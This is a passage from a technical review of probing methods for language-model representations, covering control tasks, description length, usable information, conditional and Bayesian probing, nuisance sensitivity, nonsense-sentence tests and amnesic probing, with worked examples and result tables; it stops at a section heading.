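Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, so the code is longer for a probe that needs many precise weights. The two codes gave similar results. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The code lengths here are from the online code and are given in thousands of bits.

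| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the input layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because real tags depend partly on context and random ones do not. Yet the code for the random tags is much longer, since the probe has to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings. Input-layer accuracy was higher for random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for real tags in all ten. The variational code also pruned the probe during training. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones.

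Voita and Titov's comparison with untrained layers is less clear-cut. They report that using context helps the random model less than half as much as the trained one. This holds for compression, which on dependency labels rises from 6.4 for the input layer to 10.5 for the random first layer and 15.1 for the trained one. But the code lengths behind these numbers are 175, 106 and 74, so the random layer achieves about two thirds of the trained layer's saving. Compression divides by the code length, which makes the random layer appear closer to the input layer than to the trained one.

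Description length is useful for finding out how much data or how large a probe is needed to learn a feature from given vectors. The researcher still has to choose the family of probes, the block sizes and the training method. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code length depends on the learning algorithm. Voita and Titov's ten settings varied the size of the network but did not include a linear probe.

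The size of the dataset matters too. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that description length grows without limit as labels are added. Compression partly corrects for this, but in a very large dataset the bits that come from learning the task are a tiny share of the description length, so compression reflects little besides the probe's final quality.

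Pimentel and Cotterell prefer to plot a curve over the number of training examples, $N$. At each $N$, they subtract the probe's cross-entropy from that of a guess based only on how often each label occurred in those examples. They call the difference *Bayesian mutual information*, and it is negative when the probe does worse than the guess. For English dependency labels, probes on BERT and its relatives did worse than the guess when data were scarce, because they overfitted the long vectors, while probes on fastText did better from the start. With more data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was the most informative. Which vectors make a feature "easier" to extract can therefore depend on $N$.

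### Usable information and conditional probing

As the data grow, Pimentel and Cotterell's curve levels off at the most that the chosen family of probes can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already given this quantity a definition. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that turn a vector $x$ into probabilities for a label $y$,

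the remaining uncertainty is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

where "inf" is the lowest value that functions in the family can reach or approach. *Usable information* is the number of bits by which this value is lower than the best value for functions that receive no vector. The family must also contain functions that ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, it equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear functions with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals $R^2$ times the variance of the label, up to a constant factor. A probe fitted with cross-entropy is thus an estimate of usable information for its own function family.

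Processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text but is useless to a reader without the key. Subject-verb agreement is a similar example for linear probes. Let $a$ and $b$ be the grammatical numbers of the subject and verb, coded as independent variables that are equally likely to be +1 or −1. A linear probe on $(a, b)$ extracts 0 bits about whether they agree. If a later layer computes the product $ab$ and stores it as a coordinate, a linear probe on that layer extracts 1 bit, although the mutual information was already 1 bit in the earlier layer.

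Xu and colleagues also prove that estimates of usable information are reliable for families of limited complexity, with an error bound that typically halves when the data quadruple. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, say that the choice of family has to come from outside the theory, as a hypothesis about how the model lays out the feature. They think Pimentel and colleagues' theorem shows that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate, and don't see it as a reason to give up probing.

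They then use the theory to repair a fault in ordinary baselines. Suppose a static vector gives each word's most common tag, which is right for 90% of words, and a model's vector gives the tag only for the other 10%. The model's vector alone scores far below the baseline, so subtracting one accuracy from the other gives a negative result, although the model contributes exactly what the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* gives the baseline $B$ to both probes:

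$$\text{score}([B; R]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

The first probe receives the static vector joined to the model's vector $R$, and the second receives the static vector joined to zeros. In the example, the two scores would be 100% and 90%, so $R$ would contribute 10 points.

Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to both layers of ELMo, with the input layer as the baseline. The scores are in bits.

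| Feature | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When the probe already has the word, layer 1 loses half its advantage on part of speech, so easier access to word identity partly explains the difference Hewitt and Liang found between the two layers. Layer 1 still scores slightly higher, even though the other layer has higher selectivity.

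The margin is only 0.02 bits, and the table shows that differences this small are near the limit of precision. Giving a probe the baseline as well as the representation cannot raise its best possible cross-entropy, so the true conditional score cannot be lower than the subtracted one. Yet the conditional score reported for sentiment in layer 1 is 0.01 bits lower than the subtracted score.

The change was larger in RoBERTa, where ordinary baselines suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the input layer decays, while the information that depends on context persists much deeper. The method works with any baseline, so the researcher has to choose which knowledge to treat as trivial as well as which function family to use.

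### Bayesian evidence

Immer and colleagues let the data choose the probe. They define a probe specification $P$ as a family of functions together with a prior, which says how likely each function is before anyone has seen the labels. The *evidence* for a specification is the probability that it gives to the actual labels $\pi$, averaged over all its functions:

$$p(\pi \mid R, P) = \int p(\pi \mid f)\, p(f \mid R, P)\, df$$

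An example with four words, each of which can take one of two tags, shows why this penalises needless complexity. There are 16 possible taggings. A simple specification might allow only two of them and a flexible one all 16, each giving equal probability to the taggings it allows. If the true tagging is one of the simple specification's two, the evidence is 1/2 for the simple specification and 1/16 for the flexible one, although both contain a function that fits perfectly. If the true tagging is one of the other 14, the evidence is 0 for the simple specification and still 1/16 for the flexible one, so the flexible one is preferred.

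The evidence is closely related to description length, because its negative logarithm is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who knows the vectors and the prior. Voita and Titov mostly used description length to compare real with random labels for one probe at a time. Immer and colleagues instead compared sets of vectors, using the best probe for each.

Random vectors never performed best in these experiments, so the method avoids the odd result that random vectors can match trained ones. FastText was better than BERT for tense, and for every word-level feature in Turkish, where a word's endings carry much of the grammar. BERT was better for dependency labels in all the languages tested. Linear probes rarely performed best on words or pairs of words, but even they could overfit, and the best linear probes for part of speech had many weights close to zero.

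On two of the four sentence-level tasks, a linear probe had the highest evidence for every model. But that evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors, so the probes may just have predicted the most common answer. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that the models encode the answers linearly.

The evidence is highest for the pair of vectors and probe that best balances fit to the labels against complexity. The comparison covers only the probes that the researcher includes, and Immer and colleagues included only linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. The result also depends on the priors, although their method tunes the strength of the weight penalty automatically.

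### Probes shaped like a part of the model

In the measures so far, the probe's function family is chosen by the researcher or with a statistical criterion. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, take it from the model. They argue that a probe meant to measure what a component could extract from the vectors it receives should have exactly that component's form. For the last layer, which computes a weighted sum and a softmax, the probe is again linear.

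They applied the principle to the attention head, the part of a transformer layer that brings in information from other words. A head with matrices $K$ and $Q$ gives the pair of words $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((K r_i)^\top Q r_j\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big((K r_i)^\top Q r_{j'}\big)}$$

The probe has the same formula and size, but its $K$ and $Q$ are initialized randomly and trained on a treebank. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

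Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its dependency tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from layer 7 of multilingual BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT, 25.5 from RoBERTa, and much less from an untrained BERT. The 90% share for multilingual BERT may be somewhat too high, because the 31.2-bit total comes from another neural probe, which could have missed some information. When they forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, which makes the scores symmetrical like the distances in a structural probe, the best result fell to 23 bits. A structural probe may therefore understate what attention could extract.

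With this design, the researcher no longer chooses the functions freely, but still has to choose the component. The result is also an upper limit. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of the weights BERT's own heads compute closely resemble syntax trees, so they leave open whether BERT uses the information.

### Which measures researchers use now

Control tasks have become the usual check on a probe's score. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy in their 2026 survey. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's two steps to African treebank data, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) applies control tasks to BERT and a version of Llama. Researchers probably use control tasks more for convenience than for theoretical reasons, since they only have to rerun the same probe with different labels.

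Description length is a common alternative. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code for the sound features of words, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it for gender. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with a control task on a model of time series. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) takes usable information beyond probing and applies it to comparisons between networks. Bayesian evidence and probes shaped like attention heads seem to be much rarer in recent work.

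A control task can change a study's conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes probes that predict an object's colour from the vectors of six models. In the base version of Llama, the right colour was among a non-linear probe's top ten answers 82.4% of the time, but with control labels the figure was 88.2%. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe could do well just by learning which answers occur.

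Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the vectors encode the feature. This is too strong, because a probe could also succeed by using a correlated feature that the control task does not imitate. Some recent studies therefore use controls designed to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to tell successful from failed states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. A probe might score well just by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

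Shuffling can also make a control too easy to beat. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. The control probes scored no better than a guess based on position, while the real ones were close to perfect on two of the three tasks. This rules out position as the explanation but provides little evidence about memorisation, because memorising such labels would not help a probe on new sequences. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) has a similar problem in its tests on short word sequences. The training and test sets share no sequences, so the control probe's $R^2$ is negative, and subtracting it makes selectivity higher than the real score. For example, a real $R^2$ of 0.6 and a control $R^2$ of −0.2 would give a selectivity of 0.8.

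How well selectivity works can also depend on the feature. For their control task, Li and Subramani give each word form a random label, and they compare the selectivity of linear and non-linear probes across their models. This works for inflection, which many words share. But to predict a lexeme, a probe has to recognise the word, as it does in the control task, so subtracting the control score removes much of the ability that the study set out to measure.

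In two Pythia models, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning* reports that selectivity for dependency depth and dependency length rose steadily during training but stayed negative throughout. A value fixed for each word was easier to predict than one that changes with the sentence, so the negative scores do not show that the vectors lack syntax.

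## Whether the probe reads the intended feature or a correlated one

A probe that easily beats its control task does more than memorise words, but it may still depend partly on the wrong feature. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short example of why accuracy cannot reveal this. Let $T$ be the target feature and $N$ some other feature, each either 0 or 1, and compare two probe scores:

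$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the four possible kinds of text get these scores:

| $T$ | $N$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |

Both scores rank every text that has the target feature above every text that lacks it, so both have an AUC of 1. But changing $N$ alone changes the second score by 0.7 and leaves the first unchanged. A larger test set of the same kind would not help tell the scores apart, because both would still separate the two classes perfectly.

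Klein calls $N$ a *nuisance*, meaning an attribute distinct from the target but possibly correlated with it. To measure a probe's *nuisance sensitivity*, Klein edits texts so that only the nuisance changes, then divides the average change in score by the average score difference between texts with and without the target feature. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits have no net effect on the score, and 1 means they change it as much as a change in the target would. The sensitivity of $s_2$ is $\alpha$.

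A probe can accurately predict a feature that the vectors don't encode if they encode a correlated one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test on vectors that lacked the target feature but contained another one. Accuracy was about 50% when the two features were uncorrelated, and it rose with the correlation. If the features agree in 90% of texts, a probe can predict the missing one with 90% accuracy by using the other.

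### How much equally accurate probes differ

Klein fitted linear probes to the frozen vectors of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the tokens of each text. The 70 standard probes for each pair of target and nuisance came from seven layers and three fitting methods. In the main experiment, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts. People had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models then checked the edits, and Klein counted only those both accepted.

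The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | opinion of the service | opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product reviews | negative opinion | first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
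| Product reviews | negative opinion | negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Rewriting only what a review says about the food moves the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class (top of the first row). The restaurant figures are the least certain, because only nine Qwen probes met the strict equivalence test there and the two judges jointly accepted only 41% of the edits.

Choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably avoid one that reads a correlated feature. The rank correlation between AUC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the texts and the model. Editing the target feature doesn't expose the problem either. All the near-best restaurant probes responded to changes in the service comments about as strongly as they should, regardless of how sensitive they were to food.

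### Two sources of nuisance sensitivity

A simple model shows where the sensitivity can come from. Suppose each vector is $Tu + Nv$ plus noise, where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 with cosine $c$. If $T$ and $N$ agree in a share $\rho$ of the training texts and all values are equally common, the difference of class means is $u + kv$, with $k = 2\rho - 1$. Changing the target then moves the score by $1 + kc$ and changing the nuisance moves it by $c + k$, so

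$$\text{nuisance sensitivity} = \frac{c + k}{1 + kc}$$

If the directions are at right angles, the sensitivity is $k$, which is 0.8 when the features agree 90% of the time. If the features are uncorrelated in the training data, the sensitivity is $c$. So a probe can pick up the nuisance feature from its training data or from an overlap between the two directions in the model.

Klein found both effects in artificial vectors of this form. Without overlap, sensitivity rose from about 0 when the training data were uncorrelated to about 0.75 at 90% agreement. With uncorrelated data, sensitivity rose by more than 0.8 as the overlap grew, while the AUC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03.

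In the real models, uncorrelated training data kept the net sensitivity of near-best probes within 0.08 of zero for biographies and product reviews, but for restaurant reviews it still reached 0.28 in Qwen. The directions for service and food were also closely aligned there, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so balancing the training data may not be enough when the directions for two features are similar in the model.

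The product reviews show how much the training data matter. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet when Klein imposed the same 90% agreement on both nuisances, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A probe can therefore learn to use a feature with no natural connection to its target. Such correlations also arise by accident. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency tended to overfit to the language and topic of the texts.

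### Choosing a less sensitive probe

When researchers cannot balance the training data, Klein suggests comparing probes on texts where the target and nuisance features disagree. This requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. Researchers can also estimate the directions that separate the nuisance values within each target class, project those directions out of the vectors, and fit the probe to what remains. The table gives nuisance sensitivity for Qwen after each way of choosing a probe.

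| Nuisance | Most accurate | Best where features disagree | Same rule, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The remedy lowered AUC only slightly, by at most 0.012 on average. But it works only for a nuisance that the researcher has thought of and labelled. Doing well on the conflicting texts also doesn't prove that a probe is good, because a score of $-N$ would rank those texts perfectly while ignoring the target.

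A probe for grammaticality might instead read probability, because ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. Li and Kim reversed this correlation in their training data by taking grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, then tested the resulting direction on other sets of sentences. A probe that tracked probability should have performed at chance or worse, but the largest drop in any of the 25 models was 3.19 percentage points. This is strong evidence against the probe simply detecting probability, but weaker evidence against it detecting the small loss of probability that an error itself causes, since much of the variation in sentence probability comes from length and word choice.

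Li and Kim also tested whether their direction tracks how acceptable a sentence sounds in general. Directions fitted to grammaticality succeeded on 11.2% of tests of properties such as plausibility, truth and vividness, compared with 55.9% of tests on other grammatical errors. Next, they removed from the grammaticality direction $\theta$ the part that it shares with such a direction $\phi$:

$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

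The probes worked almost as well as before. When $\phi$ was an average of other grammaticality directions, they no longer separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so the procedure can remove a signal when it targets the right direction. Li and Kim conclude that the direction reflects both grammaticality and general acceptability, but mainly grammaticality. Some acceptability information may have remained, because each test removed only one direction, either the average over 26 datasets or the most similar of the 26.

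### Sentences made of nonsense

Meaning is the main confound for a syntactic probe, so Hall Maudslay and Cotterell replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in treebank sentences with invented words, much as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They used 1,361 nonsense words, including forms with regular English endings. Any baseline that uses only word positions scored the same on the original and altered sentences.

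Both the structural probe and the version with a parser's error measure did worse on these sentences. The simplest strong baseline always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in rank correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from a baseline that links each word to the next.

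Part of this loss may come from tokenization rather than meaning. Nonsense words usually have no token of their own, so models split them into pieces, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the vector of the first piece. In GPT-2, a decoder, that vector contains no information about the rest of the word, including endings like *-s* and *-ing*, which are among the few clues to a nonsense word's grammatical role.

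In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) made nonsense sentences from real words. They replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, they replaced a verb that has an object with another verb that can take one. In a small evaluation, annotators judged 73 to 87% of the new sentences grammatical, depending on the language, compared with at most 36% for an older method.

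DepProbe extends the structural probe to predict heads and relation labels. The table gives the percentage of words for which it predicted both correctly, in multilingual BERT and in mGPT, a multilingual decoder.

| Language | BERT, ordinary | BERT, nonsense | mGPT, ordinary | mGPT, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9 | 63.8 | 52.2 | 45.7 |
| German | 80.2 | 76.2 | 79.9 | 71.8 |
| French | 70.4 | 66.1 | 64.0 | 57.3 |
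| Russian | 69.2 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 63.6 |
| Arabic | 55.5 | 47.2 | 53.4 | 39.9 |

Most of the score remains, even though the probe was trained only on ordinary sentences. In a separate English test, the share of correct heads fell by 3.6 points in both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The earlier study used different scores and probes, but GPT-2's small drop in this test fits the idea that split words caused some of its trouble in that study.

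These results make it unlikely that syntactic probes work mainly by finding pairs of words that make sense together. They do not show how much the probes rely on each word's usual grammatical behaviour, a cue that both the original and the replacement words provide.

### Sentences that vary in distance and depth

Word order is the other obvious nuisance, since so many linked words are neighbours. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and polar probes on ordinary treebank sentences and tested them on 80,000 artificial ones, with vectors from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and the larger BERT. The sentences came in four kinds:

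- *The mouse quickly and silently moves* puts adverbs between subject and verb.
- *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves* adds other nouns as well.
- *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves* nests one clause inside another.
- *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves* adds depth but keeps each subject next to its verb.

They then checked whether the predicted tree contained the link between subject and verb. When adverbs separated the two, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In nested sentences, accuracy on the innermost link also fell with each added level, although its two words are always adjacent. Within a nested sentence, though, the probes did better on the inner links, which are deeper but shorter, so distance affected accuracy more than depth did.

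On the treebank's own test sentences, accuracy also fell with distance and depth, and for links at depth 10 the probes did no better than distances between the model's raw vectors. A word's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability given the preceding words, hardly affected accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes should therefore perform better on nonsense than on long or deep links. The modest drops that Arps and colleagues found support this, although a surprising word in a real sentence is a much milder disturbance than a sentence whose words don't belong together.

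Even one extra noun can cause errors. In a sentence like *The mouse by the cat moves*, the probes tended to link the verb to both nouns and miss the link between *by* and *cat*. They made more mistakes when the two nouns had the same grammatical number, so that either could have been the subject, and when the verb had the wrong form. A probe that measured only word distance would not respond to number, so the probes must also use grammatical information in the vectors.

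The probe's preference for neighbouring words could come from its training data, where links between adjacent words are by far the most common. In Klein's terms, adjacency is a nuisance correlated with the target in the treebank. Diego-Simón and colleagues also consider whether the preference comes from a linear probe distorting a curved layout or from errors in the language model's own encoding. Training the same probe on sentences with many long links would help separate these explanations. If accuracy on long links then rose sharply in new constructions, the vectors must already have contained the information.

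Across the treebank, the probes still recovered links far more accurately than raw vector distances or word distance did, so they measure more than word order.

### Directions that change with the wording

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the choice of prompt wording affects a direction meant to separate tests of a model from ordinary use. The direction is the average vector for prompts that announce a test minus the average for prompts that look like normal requests. Noël wrote six wordings for each kind of prompt, placed them around the same task texts, and tested all 36 pairings in ten models.

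Two directions built with the same wording from different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. This is well above the near-zero cosine expected of random directions, so the wordings have something in common. But the average includes pairs of directions that share one of their two wordings. Noël attributes only 27.3% of the variance in direction to what all combinations of wordings share, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 when both wordings differ.

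The wording also changed how the probe's score related to model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. A researcher who used only one wording could have reported that larger models separate the two situations better, or that they do so worse. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and adding test items barely helps.

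This concept is not a linguistic feature, and a probe for part of speech or tree depth usually takes its vectors from treebank sentences without a prompt around them. The numbers therefore don't apply to such probes, but the cause of the problem does. A difference of averages contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples, including their wording. Li and Kim used the same kind of probe for grammaticality, where the choice of example sentences matters in the way the prompt does here. Their direction also worked on other kinds of error, which is evidence that it doesn't just reflect one template. Repeating the experiment with several wordings is more important in studies that put words into a fixed prompt, as some work on synonyms and antonyms does.

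### Predicting the vectors from the features

The tests so far change the data but still predict a feature from the vectors. Shen and colleagues instead predict the vectors from the features, which can also separate correlated features. Their *encoding probe* is a ridge regression fitted with all the features and then with one group left out at a time. Its error is the *unexplained variance*, $1 - R^2$, on held-out data. The increase in error when a group is left out is that group's contribution beyond what the other groups supply.

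Suppose a model's vector is a single number $w$ that depends only on which word it represents. Let $w$ and the part of speech $p$ each be +1 or −1 equally often, and let them agree for 90% of words. An ordinary probe predicts the part of speech with 90% accuracy, although the model encodes only $w$. An encoding probe, which predicts the vector from the features, leaves no variance unexplained when it uses both $w$ and $p$. Removing $p$ keeps the unexplained variance at 0, but removing $w$ raises it to 0.36, so the encoding probe attributes the vector to the word alone.

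Suppose the model also stores $p$ as a second number. Removing either feature raises the unexplained variance to 0.18, and removing both raises it to 1. The encoding probe attributes 0.18 to each feature and leaves the remaining 0.64, which either could explain, unattributed. Conditional probing also controls for a correlated feature, but it measures how well a probe predicts one target, while the encoding probe compares several groups of features on one scale.

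For BERT, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. Their vocabulary group was each word's static fastText vector, which has 100 numbers. The syntax group contained the word's position, the sentence's length and four features from an automatic parser: part of speech, dependency label, the word's depth in the tree and the depth of the whole tree. Vocabulary made the larger contribution, but removing syntax also raised the unexplained variance in every layer. They conclude that vocabulary alone cannot account for the syntactic information in BERT's vectors.

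The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out two other explanations. The syntax group includes word position, and BERT adds a vector for each position to its input, so some of the group's contribution may have little to do with syntax. The fastText vectors also only partly capture word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them only 62.8% of the time, so the part-of-speech labels may supply facts about the word itself that the vocabulary group lacks. A stricter test would give the encoder each word's identity and treat position as a separate group.

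Vocabulary has a larger effect partly because its vector is larger. In a speech model, Shen and colleagues compressed the vocabulary vector from 100 numbers to 25, and it kept only about 57% of its contribution; at 10 numbers, it kept 29%. The unexplained variance also depends on the scale of the vectors' directions, unlike the best score of an unrestricted linear probe. Stretching a direction that carries syntax would make syntax look more important without adding any information.

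An encoding probe is still correlational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. It can separate only the features that the researcher supplies, so an effect attributed to one of them may come from a feature the researcher left out. Even if a feature does contribute to the vectors, that does not show that later layers use it.

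## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model can carry a feature in its vectors without using it. Suppose the vectors in a model's last layer have two coordinates. The first is +1 for past-tense words and −1 for present-tense words, and the model computes its output from the second coordinate alone. A linear probe can predict tense perfectly, and the two tenses lie 2 apart on the first axis. But setting the first coordinate to 0 for every word doesn't change the output.

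There are therefore three separate claims: that a probe can decode a feature, that the feature has a certain geometry, and that the model's output depends on that geometry. Held-out accuracy above suitable baselines supports the claim about decoding, and comparing function families supports the one about geometry. To show dependence, researchers have to change the vectors, run the rest of the model and check how its output changes.

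### Features that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They restricted the training data so that a chosen feature could not help with the task. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison models on equally large samples of mixed pairs. Then they froze the models and fitted probes to the sentence vectors, using other sentences, some with each value of the feature.

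The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Feature | GloVe start, mixed | GloVe start, constant | Random start, mixed | Random start, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probes could decode a feature about equally well whether or not it was useful for the task. Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors used to initialize the models, and training on the task put little pressure on the models to remove it. A second experiment used artificial strings, half of which had the letter *c* inserted at random. A probe detected the letter well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller vectors lowered the probe's accuracy but not the model's, so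 models may keep irrelevant information partly because their vectors have spare capacity.

The result shows that a high probe score is not evidence that the model uses the feature. It is no reason to think that BERT ignores tense, because the models tested were bag-of-words and recurrent models with a narrow task, while BERT is trained to predict words, and tense helps with that.

### Removing a feature from BERT

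*Amnesic probing* tests for use by deleting a feature. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proceed as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the feature from BERT's vectors.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every vector.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until a probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and measure its accuracy.
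5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare.

For a single direction $w$ of length 1, step 2 is $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$. If $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $w \cdot h = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $w$. The repetition is necessary because a new probe can often find the same feature along other directions, and the random control is necessary because deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they encode.

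The table shows results for the last layer of the smaller BERT when the word to predict is hidden. All values are percentages except the number of directions. With nothing removed, BERT correctly predicts 57.0% of the words in the data for the first three rows and 57.7% in the data for the other rows.

| Feature | Probe | Most common label | Directions removed | Words, random removal | Words, feature removed |
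|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

A probe easily finds where phrases start, but removing that information from BERT's representations lowers its word-prediction accuracy by only 0.6 points more than removing random directions does. Removing information about 12 part-of-speech tags lowers accuracy by 21 points more than removing random directions. Accuracy fell most on function words. On determiners it dropped from 82.3% to 16.6%, while on nouns it dropped only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences BERT replaced *and* with *rotate* and *a* with *final*.

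The dependency row is uninformative because the vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 820 random directions removes the whole space and leaves nothing to predict from. When the words were visible, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions. Removing random directions cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, and removing targeted ones cut it to 7.1%. That difference is weak support for their conclusion that dependency labels matter for word prediction.

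The reported rank correlation between a feature's probe accuracy and its importance was also close to zero, about 0.09 with visible words. With only six features, though, a correlation would have had to be nearly 0.9 to be significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a feature's probe accuracy may not match its importance.

A removed direction may also carry other features. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back to the model and retrained its prediction step. For the 12 tags, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. They take this recovery as a sign that the removal was selective. But the correct tag of a hidden word is a strong hint that BERT did not have before, so the gain could conceal damage to other features.

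Removal from an earlier layer is harder to interpret. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently rebuilt much of the information, either from non-linear traces or from other words. A small effect on the output therefore does not prove that the model did not use the feature.

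### Erasing with the smallest possible change

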